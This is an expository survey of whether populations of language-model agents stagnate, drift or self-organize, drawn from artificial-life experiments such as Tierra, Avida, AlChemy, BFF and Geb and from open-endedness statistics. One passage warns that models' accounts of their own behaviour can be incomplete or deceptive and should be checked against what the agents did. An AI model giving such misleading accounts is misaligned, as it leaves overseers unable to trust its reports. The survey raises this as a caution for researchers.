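# Do populations of interacting language-model agents stagnate or self-organize?

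## What would count as stagnation, drift or self-organization in a population of agents?

A large language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop. Software describes the surroundings to the model, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and includes the result in the next description. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of what has happened.

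A population is a set of agents whose outputs can change one another's inputs. Since 2023, researchers have placed such populations in simulated towns, in video games and on social networks, often with nobody directing them. The agents may settle into repetition, wander from one thing to the next, or build lasting coordination. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because a busy population can look much the same in all three.

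### What an agent keeps, and how it reaches other agents

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a without changing the model's parameters. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because its software pastes the earlier turns into each new prompt. The prompt has a maximum length, so an agent that runs for weeks needs persistent memory, meaning information that outlasts a single call. This memory is usually a set of files or a database, and the harness copies the relevant parts into the prompt. It may be private to one agent or shared by many.

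When nobody retrains the model, anything a population establishes can persist only in the text of prompts, memory files and shared documents. The population amounts to a fixed rule applied repeatedly to a changing body of text, with some randomness in the choice of words. A comparison with much simpler rule systems therefore has some basis.

Agents can influence one another directly or indirectly (Gershenson, Trianni and colleagues, 2019, *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*). Direct messages are fast, but sender and receiver have to be available at the same time. Indirect influence, which biologists call stigmergy, works through traces in a shared environment, such as the pheromone trails that ants follow. Traces persist, so agents that never meet can still coordinate, and later traces can add to earlier ones. An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind for others to find, such as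 a text, program or device. The two routes overlap for language-model agents, because a message that stays on a public board is also an artifact.

### One message board, four histories

Suppose 100 agents share a message board. Each reads some recent posts several times a day and may reply, post or do nothing. Every week a few agents leave, and new ones with empty memories replace them. Nobody has given the population a task.

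A population of agents stagnates when no new structure appears that lasts or that agents build upon, even if the agents remain very active. On a stagnant message board, for example, nearly every post after the first few days might be a friendly greeting followed by a remark on the value of working together, and this might still be true a month later. If boards with quite different opening posts all end in the same greetings, the greetings are an attractor, which is an output or state that repeated interaction tends to return to from many starting points.

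On another board, the agents discuss gardening in March, tax law in May and shipwrecks in July, because each reply strays a little from the post before it. This is drift, change over time that isn't driven by selection or coordination. (Selection is any process by which some agents, strategies or artifacts survive or spread more than others because of what they do.) Drift can be biased: if the model slightly favors philosophy, the board will move towards philosophy without any agent aiming for it. An observer can easily mistake drift for fashion or culture. A neutral control, a comparison run in which survival or copying is random, helps distinguish them. If topics rise and fall just as sharply when the software shows agents randomly chosen posts, their popularity on the original board needs no further explanation.

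Suppose one agent starts putting a subject tag at the top of each post. Tagged posts are easier to find, other agents copy the habit, newcomers learn it from the posts they read, and it continues after all the original agents have left. This is self-organization, meaning lasting population-level order that arises from local interaction and that no one assigned. Each part of the definition needs its own check. Agent turnover tests whether the order lasts. Researchers also need to read the operator's instructions, because an instruction to keep the board tidy would make the order partly the operator's doing. They also need to test agents in isolation, because if every copy of the model tags its posts on an empty board, the uniformity comes from the model and not from interaction. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed, could hide all old posts from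 newcomers to test whether the habit dies out.

Open-endedness is the continued production of new structures that agents keep and build upon, with no fixed end point. On the last board, the tags lead to an index, then to a program that merges duplicate tags, and then to a procedure for settling disputes over merges, and each step relies on the one before. The tagging board without these later steps organized itself once and then stagnated. The labels therefore describe periods in a population's history, and a single label need not fit the whole of it.

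Researchers use these words in different ways. Gershenson (2024) writes in *Self-Organizing Systems* that a system can be called self-organizing when its elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour, and that the term describes a way of looking at a system more than a property it has. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who coined the phrase "self-organizing system" in 1947, later warned that if we call an attractor "organized", almost any system organizes itself. The board of greetings would qualify by that standard. Gershenson's example of a useless application is the average height of a population, which can be described without reference to how its members interact. The same is true of greetings that each agent would have written without interacting. Greetings that spread by imitation are a harder case, but they probably show a little order followed by a lot of stagnation.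 Gershenson also shows that the same system can appear to gain or lose order depending on how the observer groups its states, which is a good reason to choose the measure before the run begins.

Open-endedness has a formal definition, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). A system is open-ended for a given observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the artifact of time T after seeing everything up to time t. The two conditions are then:

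- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Endless greetings do not meet the novelty condition, and random characters do not meet the learnability condition because a longer history of characters does not help predict the next one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the same conditions and places language models with added memory on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

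Pure drift, however, meets both conditions. Suppose the board's topic takes a random walk through an unbounded space, in independent steps with mean zero and variance σ². At time t, the best forecast of the topic at time T is the last position seen, and its expected squared error is (T − t)σ². This error grows with T and shrinks as t approaches T. The requirement that agents keep new structures and build on them excludes drift.

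### The first agent societies

This line of work begins with *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which placed 25 agents in a small simulated town and gave each a paragraph of biography and a running record of its experiences. The researchers planted the idea of a Valentine's Day party in one agent's memory. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew of the party, and five of the 12 invited agents turned up. The share of possible pairs in which both agents knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. But the run was too short to reveal any lasting order, and the idea of the party came from the researchers.

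A year later, in *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the building game Minecraft. Thirty agents with identical personalities and a common goal, to survive together and create an efficient village, divided into farmers, miners, guards and other roles within 20 minutes. When Altera removed the module that agents used to model one another's intentions, the roles became alike and stopped persisting. This is fair evidence that interaction mattered, though only over a very short period. Other results depended more on the designers, who wrote the tax law that the agents obeyed and amended, and who supplied 20 priests to spread a religion. Altera had designed its agents to avoid the repetitive loops in which earlier language-model agents often became stuck. Even so, when 49 agents were placed too far apart to interact, their combined collection stalled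 at about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 kinds of item in four-hour runs. Altera concluded that agents built on models of existing human knowledge cannot show institutions such as democracy or money arising from scratch. Both studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their methods are more relevant to present agents than their failures are.

### The argument that most populations produce nothing

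A common intuition holds that such efforts are bound to disappoint. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Most systems of fixed rules, left to run, give fixed, repetitive or noisy behaviour.
2. A population of agents is a typical system of this sort.
3. Adding agents adds interactions but no direction.
4. So most populations of agents produce nothing of interest.

The best-known support for the claim about rule systems comes from cellular automata. A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding one of k values. At every tick all the cells change together, and each takes a new value that depends on its own present value and those of its neighbours up to r places away. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, ran many such rules from random starting rows and sorted the results into four classes. For rules that depend only on the sum of the values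 in the neighbourhood, he found these approximate shares:

| Class | Behaviour | k=2, r=1 | k=2, r=2 | k=2, r=3 | k=3, r=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every cell ends up the same | 50% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2 | Separate stable or repeating patterns | 25% | 16% | 11% | 19% |
| 3 | Chaotic, noise-like patterns | 25% | 53% | 73% | 60% |
| 4 | Complex local structures, some long-lived | 0% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

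Nine rules in ten or more are therefore still, repetitive or noisy. As the rules grow, more of them are noisy and fewer are still because, as Wolfram explains in *Frequencies of [cellular automaton] classes*, once any element of a rule produces chaotic behaviour, that behaviour dominates the system. Other kinds of rule produce complex behaviour even less often. Among the 4,096 smallest Turing machines, simple devices that read and write symbols on a tape, only 12 do anything other than repeat when started on a blank tape, according to *Distribution of behavior [in Turing machines]*, though the share rises as the machines gain states and symbols. For randomly chosen multiway systems, which rewrite a string in several ways at once, Wolfram puts the more complex cases at one in several million in *Frequency of behavior [in multiway systems]*.

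The claim about rule systems can thus be tested by enumeration, and it holds up well for these families. However, Wolfram first drew the classes by eye, and he allowed that exceptional starting rows may behave differently from the rest. The claim also depends on what "left to run" means. Any finite cellular automaton must eventually repeat itself because it has a finite number of states, but 100 two-valued cells have more than 10³⁰ possible states, so a great deal can happen before it repeats.

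The argument is weakest where it assumes that agent populations are "typical". Wolfram's percentages describe rules picked without regard to what they do, and nobody picks language models that way. Their training text is full of filing systems, meeting procedures and constitutions, and a designer has usually chosen the setting as well. When we know this much about a case, how rare a behavior is among all possible rules is a poor guide to it. The online notebook *Self-Organization* (1997) points out that we expect things left alone to get messy, but that many exceptions are now known. There is no agreed list of possible agent populations to sample from, so no experiment can settle whether they are typical, and the "most" in the conclusion has no definite value.

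Experiments can investigate whether interaction gives a population direction. Researchers can add or remove a shared record, scarcity, selection or imitation, and compare what the population does. Artificial-life researchers ran similar experiments for decades with self-copying programs, which resemble agent populations more closely than cellular automata do.

### The case for a richer medium

Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, accept part of the pessimist's picture. A language model on its own, they write, is an inert artefact. They compare it to a cell in a body: complicated inside, but of interest to the biologist of whole organisms mainly for how it interacts with other cells. Their proposal is that a population of agents becomes a new medium for artificial life when it has the following features:

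- Each agent has a persistent memory.
- Agents share a stock of tools and skills that they can extend.
- Agents can act without a prompt from outside, or decline to act when one arrives.
- Some pattern of connections determines which agents communicate, and they do so in natural language.
- The surroundings are shared and persist.

Agents differ most from the units of older media in what they can do. A cell in a cellular automaton must update at every tick, and its only output is one value on a grid. An agent can ignore a post, write a program, or edit the memory file that will shape its next action. When it shares a tool, other agents can use it and combine it with their own, so the set of possible actions grows during the run. Najarro and colleagues see this as a concrete mechanism for open-endedness that an experimenter can follow step by step, because the artifacts are readable. On the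 message board, for example, one could trace the tagging rule from its first use to the hundredth agent that adopted it.

This is a good answer to anyone who applies Wolfram's percentages directly to agents, but a weaker answer to the complaint about direction. A richer medium makes more structures possible without making any of them likely, and the larger rules in Wolfram's own tables were mostly noisier. Training does give language models a direction, but it may lead to a filing rule or to endless greetings. Najarro and colleagues grant that norm formation and the division of roles depend on what the models learned in pretraining, not on the agents' capacity to act for themselves.

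Their paper is a perspective piece with no experiment of its own. It reviews other people's systems, including the agent-only social network Moltbook, and concludes that the most interesting behaviour comes from agents interacting in shared environments, not from cleverer prompts. None of the reviews separates the effect of interaction from that of prompts. The paper does offer a suitable standard for doing so, counting a result as emergent only if it persists when incidental details of the implementation change. It also warns that models' accounts of their own behaviour can be incomplete or deceptive. If an agent on the board gives a sensible reason for tagging its posts, that explanation still needs to be checked against what the agent did.

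## What did self-copying programs do when left to evolve?

A self-copying program writes a second copy of its own instructions elsewhere in the computer's memory when it runs. If copies sometimes contain errors and memory is limited, some versions will leave more copies than others, so selection happens without anyone setting a goal. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial media, have run such programs for more than thirty years. Their experiments are the longest record of what a population of programs does when nobody directs it.

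### Tierra: parasites from a single flipped bit

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Every program in Tierra has its own processor, and a scheduler gives each processor a slice of time in turn. Once memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that cause errors are removed sooner. Bits flip at random in memory, and more often during copying. A program can write only to its own blocks of memory, but it can read and run the code of any other program.

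That last rule made parasites possible. A Tierra program does not jump to a numbered address. It gives a short pattern, and its processor searches the nearby memory for the complementary pattern. A parasite can then arise as follows:

1. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the program.
2. One flipped bit turns 1100 into 1110. The program now finds an "end" near its middle and calculates its own length as 45 instructions.
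3. It therefore copies only its first 45 instructions, and the offspring has no copying routine.
4. When the offspring tries to run that routine, the search finds nothing in its own code and continues into neighbouring memory, usually for up to 200 to 400 instructions. If a complete program lies within that distance, the offspring's processor runs the neighbour's routine and copies the offspring.

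A parasite has little more than half as much code to copy as its host, so it outcompetes the host for space. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within reach, and the hosts recover. With mutation switched off, the two populations rise and fall in cycles. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They are not unique to Tierra, and Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that the emergence of parasites in evolving systems of self-copiers "appears to be inevitable".

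In some runs, programs of 79 instructions then dominated for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Ray tested this resistance by placing one parasite between two 79-instruction programs. The parasite made some copies and soon died out, whereas in the same test with the ancestor it persisted indefinitely. Eventually a parasite of 51 instructions appeared that could coexist with the resistant hosts. Ray tested 14 other versions of the same length, and none could coexist with them.

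Some programs, called hyper-parasites, used parasites to copy themselves. When a parasite's processor entered a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the processor's record of which program to copy, so the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours. Cheaters of 27 instructions followed, which captured control as it passed between neighbours.

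Ray wrote the ancestor and designed the instruction set so that a fair number of random changes would leave a program working, but he wrote none of these relationships into the system. They depended on programs running one another's code, and another experiment suggests that they sustained variety. With mutation turned off, a community began with 20 sizes of self-copier, and only the eight smallest survived. When Ray repeated the run with one kind of parasite added, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite's.

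Innovation then slowed. In long runs where the scheduler favoured neither large nor small programs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, the population shifted to programs 400 to 800 instructions long, and long quiet periods alternated with short chaotic ones. Two communities died out after their programs grew to 700 to 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same. At Ray's usual copying error rate, roughly a third to two-thirds of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program would contain a new error, so few lineages could have stayed unchanged over many generations.

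Some of the changes just made the programs shorter and faster. In 1992 the University of Delaware's Messenger reported a 22-instruction program that copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Tierra eventually stopped producing new kinds of program, and later measurements found no growth in the programs' complexity. Ray had described the system as capable of open-ended evolution, and the early sequence of parasites, resistance and counter-resistance does look open-ended, since each step relied on the one before.

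### Avida: a hard function and its stepping stones

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown first designed the Avida platform in 1993. By default, its programs cannot read or run one another's code, so parasites cannot evolve as they did in Tierra. Programs can earn extra processor time by solving logic problems, which allows selection to favor abilities other than faster copying.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution produces features that need many parts working together. Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but not solve any problem. A program could read 32-bit strings and output another string. A program that output the correct answer for one of nine logic functions ran faster from then on, by a factor of 2 for the two easiest functions and 32 for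 the hardest, EQU. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write took 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

They varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
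| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

None of the populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tested more distinct programs than the populations also rewarded for simpler functions, about 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million. Because simpler functions earned them no reward, selection did not preserve the ones from which other populations had built EQU. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU needed 35 instructions when it first appeared, and 22 of those were also used for simpler functions.

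The middle row shows that populations could reach EQU by different routes. The researchers tried all 36 ways of withholding one or two of the eight simpler rewards, and EQU still evolved at least once under each. So a population needed some of the simpler rewards, but no particular one or pair. Some populations also reached EQU through a harmful mutation. In the closely traced population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program able to perform EQU, the program lost EQU as well. EQU also depended on a harmful mutation in two more of the 23 successful populations.

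The researchers rewarded the intermediate steps, which arguably biased the experiment toward its result. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be rewarded, and this is a sound point about evolution. But the experiment is less helpful as evidence about systems left alone, because the researchers chose which functions to reward and graded the rewards by difficulty. The list of rewards was also finite. The most common program at the end of the traced run performed all nine functions, so it could gain further only by copying itself more efficiently.

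### AlChemy: functions that make one another

Tierra and Avida began with a working self-copier. In the early 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss asked what a population would do if it started without one. Their system, AlChemy, uses the lambda calculus, a notation in which any function can take another function as input and return a function as output. AlChemy starts with a population of random functions. It then repeatedly picks two, applies one to the other, simplifies the result, adds it to the population and deletes a function at random to keep the number constant.

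Fontana and Buss reported that the population usually collapsed into copies of the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, so it copies itself when applied to itself. When they blocked all reactions that copied an input, the population settled into sets of functions that produced one another, though no member copied itself. They also described composites of two such sets, held together by functions that the sets produced jointly. Germán Kruszewski and Tomáš Mikolov object, in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021), that AlChemy reached each of these outcomes only after outside intervention.

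Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024) partly answer them in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, using the original code to run 1,000 simulations without the block on copying. Many ended with only a few distinct functions, as Fontana and Buss had found, but some kept tens or hundreds, even when the researchers repeatedly added random new functions. Most of these organizations also survived when the researchers replaced 90% of their functions with the identity function, although what remained often bore little resemblance to the original organization.

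Mathis and colleagues merged 455 pairs of organizations that had formed separately in AlChemy, to see whether they would combine into something larger. In about 68% of cases, the mixture kept almost nothing of either organization. In 27%, one displaced the other, and in only 5% did both persist. Organizations thus formed readily in AlChemy but rarely combined into larger ones.

The method of generating the initial random functions also determined whether anything interesting appeared. With a different method, every population tested quickly collapsed to the identity function, even when copying was blocked. These functions were so reactive that they soon reached an inert end state.

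### Self-copiers from random bytes

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) applied AlChemy's method of random collisions to more conventional programs. Its main experiments use BFF, an adaptation of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. The population, or soup, starts with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, increase or decrease a byte by one, and form loops.

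In each round, or epoch, the software pairs the programs at random and joins each pair end to end. It runs the resulting 128 bytes as one program, then cuts them in half and returns both halves to the soup. Instructions and data share the same string, so the code can rewrite either partner as it runs. The software does not score the programs, and their number never changes. A self-copier is a string that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. The two copies can then overwrite two more partners, and so on until copies fill the soup. The researchers detected such takeovers by compressing the soup, since many copies of one string compress well and random bytes do not.

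Self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To check that they had not been present from the start, the researchers also did 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs and saw three takeovers. When they planted one working self-copier at the start of such short runs, it took over 22% of the time. About half of the long runs still ended in a takeover with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. But none of these comparisons removed the interaction, so they could not show how quickly self-copiers would appear without it.

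Two of the original researchers helped to supply that control in July 2026. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, wrote a detector that tests whether an individual program reliably copies itself, which allowed them to record the first self-copier even if it never spread. With interaction, it appeared on average after 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested, because each interaction can change two programs. They then switched interaction off and changed bytes at random instead. The table gives the average number of programs tested before a self-copier appeared, in millions:

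| Share of bytes changed per step | All byte values equally likely | Byte mix recorded from a live soup | Half instructions | Half instructions or the value 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 1.7 | 0.45 | 0.094 |
| 1 in 50 | 200 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 440 | 19 | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 200 | 950 | 35 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

(The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart, so that copying starts at the same place in both partners.)

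Before a takeover, an interaction in the soup changes 1% to 2% of the bytes, so the two middle rows are the closest comparison. There, self-copiers appeared 40 to 90 times faster through interaction than through evenly random mutation, but somewhat more slowly than through mutation that the researchers had weighted toward instructions. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for self-copiers. That seems right, though the best mixes in the table rely on knowledge of what a self-copier needs, which is not available in a soup.

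Self-copiers can take over a population only if programs interact, however many of them arise by separate mutation. Knierim and colleagues also blocked interactions that combined previously separate pieces of code beyond a set limit. Self-copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. The 2024 experiments therefore remain good evidence that interaction can organize a soup, but weaker evidence that it is needed to produce the first self-copier.

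How readily self-copiers arise also depends on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, nearly every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier they could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed one of 25 bytes, but that did not arise by itself either. Self-copiers planted by hand spread quickly in both SUBLEQ and the variant.

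The programs kept changing after self-copiers took over. In soups that ran the instruction set of a real processor, the Z80, a more robust kind of self-copier often replaced an early community of them. It used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory. This was an improvement at copying, however, and in one of the Forth experiments later self-copiers stayed broadly similar to the early ones. The researchers leave open how complex such systems can become.

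Another study, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (July 2026), placed random programs on grids divided into niches, each with its own polynomial to compute. Programs that computed theirs correctly interacted more often, but the software running the experiment never copied them. Over a million epochs, self-copying and correct computation consistently emerged together on linear, quadratic and cubic problems. The two abilities supported each other because programs that could not copy themselves were soon overwritten, and among those that could, the better solvers had more chances to spread. Unlike Avida, this setup doesn't need a hand-written ancestor, but it still depends on an outside list of tasks.

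### Do larger worlds help?

Perhaps these systems stopped because they were small. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of size in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. They simulated foragers on grids from 64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024 cells, with populations of more than 60,000. A small neural network without memory controls each forager. The foragers receive no reward or training. A forager that gathers enough water, energy and biomass (the material bodies are made of) can produce an offspring, whose network is a slightly altered copy of its parent's.

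One world was a beach beside water. Early foragers often wandered inland, failed to find their way back and died. Their remains piled up on land, and because the total biomass was fixed, the population in the water shrank. Foragers without a sense of direction often died out, but those with a built-in compass could evolve to walk inland, eat and return, which the researchers call mining. Mining appeared in every run with a compass on grids of 256 × 256 cells or more. On smaller grids, it appeared less reliably and populations died out more often. Additional runs and a statistical model of their timing indicated that larger worlds made extinction rarer and mining quicker to appear.

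In an all-water world, foragers that could see moved less, ate more and attacked less often than blind ones, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed. Here too, large worlds made the differences between sighted and blind foragers clearer and more consistent from run to run.

In the main experiments, the starting population grew in proportion to the area, so the results do not separate the effect of space from the effect of population size. Part of the advantage may be that a bigger population produces more mutations per step and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. A large area did not prevent stagnation either. In one run on a 256 × 256 grid, foragers had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population then remained largely stable until the run ended at step 2,000,000.

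On this evidence, many systems of self-copying programs develop order when left alone. Researchers had usually chosen the language or the starting material with some care, though, and SUBLEQ and the second version of AlChemy show that a less suitable choice can give worse results. Order rarely kept growing. The clearest case of complex structure built on simpler structure came from Avida, where people had laid out the steps in advance. Language-model agents start with far more than random bytes, so it would not be surprising if some order arose among them, though it would be more surprising if they kept building on it.

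## Why do evolving programs stop producing anything new, and how can one tell?

Tierra and Avida both reached a point after which little new appeared, but that point is hard to find by watching the programs. Even in a stalled population, programs keep mutating, copying themselves and dying, so the list of programs keeps changing. A useful measure has to distinguish the changes that selection preserves from all the others.

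### Counting what persists

The most widely used measure comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. The researcher first chooses what to count as a component. It can be anything that a population inherits and can lose, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component i gets a counter. Write Δᵢ(k) = 1 if the component exists at time step k, and 0 if it does not. The statistics are then:

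- Activity of a component: aᵢ(t) = Σ Δᵢ(k), summed over all steps k ≤ t, while the component exists, and 0 when it does not.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) / D(t), summed over all components.
- New activity: N(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) / D(t), summed only over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

Harmful innovations usually disappear quickly and useful ones stay, so Bedau and colleagues treat a component's age as a rough sign of its usefulness. But useless components can also last a long time through luck. To measure how long, the researchers run a neutral shadow, a second population without selection, alongside the real one. Whenever a program is born in the real run, a randomly chosen shadow program reproduces, and whenever one dies, a random shadow program dies too. The mutation rate is the same in both. The shadow has a larger share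 of young components and a smaller share of old ones than the real run. The age at which the two distributions cross is the threshold for treating age as a sign of usefulness, and a₀ and a₁ mark a narrow band around it.

An invented example has three components, A, B and C. In the real run, A is useful and never dies out, B vanishes after one step, and C arises at step 3 and stays. In the shadow, all three come and go by chance.

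| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With selection:** counters of A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 5, 0, 3 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Shadow:** counters of A, B, C | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
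| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counters of 3 or more occur only with selection, so the band for new activity here contains only the value 3. A reaches it at step 3 and C at step 5, and each contributes 3/2 = 1.5. Bedau and colleagues then subtract the shadow run's values from the real run's. At step 5 this leaves a mean activity of 4 − 2 = 2 and a new activity of 1.5. At step 3 the mean activity was 2 in both runs, so it was not yet evidence of selection.

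The long-term trends in these statistics define three classes. A statistic is unbounded if its maximum keeps growing at least in proportion to time, and positive if its long-run average stays above zero.

| Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | bounded | zero | zero | all neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interaction |
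| Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate according to inherited strings of letters. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, its rate of interaction and the resources agents must give up to stay alive, and never found unbounded activity. Diversity kept rising in two sets of fossil data, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

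The comparison is imperfect. The researchers used no shadow for the fossil data because they assumed that a badly adapted family would probably go extinct before leaving a trace. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Both definitions describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so anyone who applies them to a finite run has to extrapolate.

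### Geb, and the arguments about the test

Researchers have used the unbounded class as a test for open-ended evolution, and the best-supported claim that an artificial system passes it is Alastair Channon's, for his system Geb. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes a grid of 20 × 20 squares, each with room for one agent. An agent's genes contain rules for growing a small neural network, which takes input from the networks of nearby agents and controls whether the agent turns, moves, mates, or kills the agent in front. Geb has no outside score, so all selection comes from what agents do to one another. The components are parts of the growth rules, and a rule counts only if an agent uses it.

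In a typical run of 6 million time steps, new activity was positive and mean activity kept rising well above the shadow's. Diversity stayed bounded because there were at most 400 agents and each network could have up to 20 nodes. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this route to unbounded activity in a footnote and said they had never observed it.

Channon then argued that the test Geb had just passed had two flaws. The shadow starts out identical to the real population but drifts away from it, so after a few million steps it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population. And when diversity is bounded, one component that never dies, such as component A in the example, can alone push the mean up forever. So Channon reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. A component's counter now rose only if the component was present in the real run and missing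 from the shadow, and fell if it was present only in the shadow. He also required the median activity to grow, in addition to the mean. Geb passed this version too, although 5 of the 20 runs failed. The population effectively died out in three of them, and in the other two the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

Carlo Maley had already challenged the test by building dull systems to pass it. In the most successful of his toy models, parasites spread over a grid of hosts with fixed bit patterns, and a parasite does better the more closely its bits match its host's. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, reports that this model shows unbounded activity while the grid is still filling up, and adds that nobody would be satisfied with it as an example of open-ended evolution. Channon does not accept the result, because the model had less new activity than its shadow.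 Maley had expected the two curves to cross if the model kept growing. Stout and Spector (2005) later tried to pass the test with random drift, fixed goals and goals that changed at regular intervals, but none of their systems qualified as unbounded, according to Channon (2024), in *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*.

A harder objection to answer, also from Maley, is that counters based on age would miss adaptations that don't last. In an arms race, a good adaptation may spread quickly and then vanish when the other side responds. He suggests counting components that spread faster than chance allows. The original counters could underrate the kind of evolution seen early in Tierra, between parasites and resistant hosts.

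The shadow makes a large difference in practice. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran the Tree of Life Simulation 20 times for 2 million steps each. Its simple agents eat one another and reproduce. They judged total activity to be unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After they subtracted a regularly reset shadow, total activity was bounded in all 20 runs, and new activity was almost always zero. The totals even became negative after the subtraction, perhaps because the shadow's random selection preserved more variety than real selection did. De Pinho and Sinapayen classified the curves by eye. They also counted only genes, so the simulation might still pass at the level of species.

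That caveat applies to every use of these statistics, because the researcher must choose the components in advance. If single cells began to form bodies, a count of cell types might show a burst of activity but would not show what had happened. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) repeats a stronger form of the worry, that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. This seems a good reason to inspect what evolved as well as the curves. Geb provides the best statistical evidence for open-ended evolution in a computer, since as of 2024 it was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the normalized test, but it is hard to inspect. Channon could explain its first dominant species, whose members turned in tight circles while mating and killing, and some of the "rebels" that evolved to exploit them,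 but the later networks were too complicated to understand.

### Four proposed conditions

The statistics can show that a system has stalled but not why. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions that any open-ended system must meet:

1. Individuals must do something nontrivial before they can reproduce, and the first individual must already be able to do it.
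2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting this requirement, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in the way the system represents individuals should limit their size or complexity.

Soros and Stanley leave open whether these conditions are also sufficient. The conditions include neither competition nor a fitness score, since nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others.

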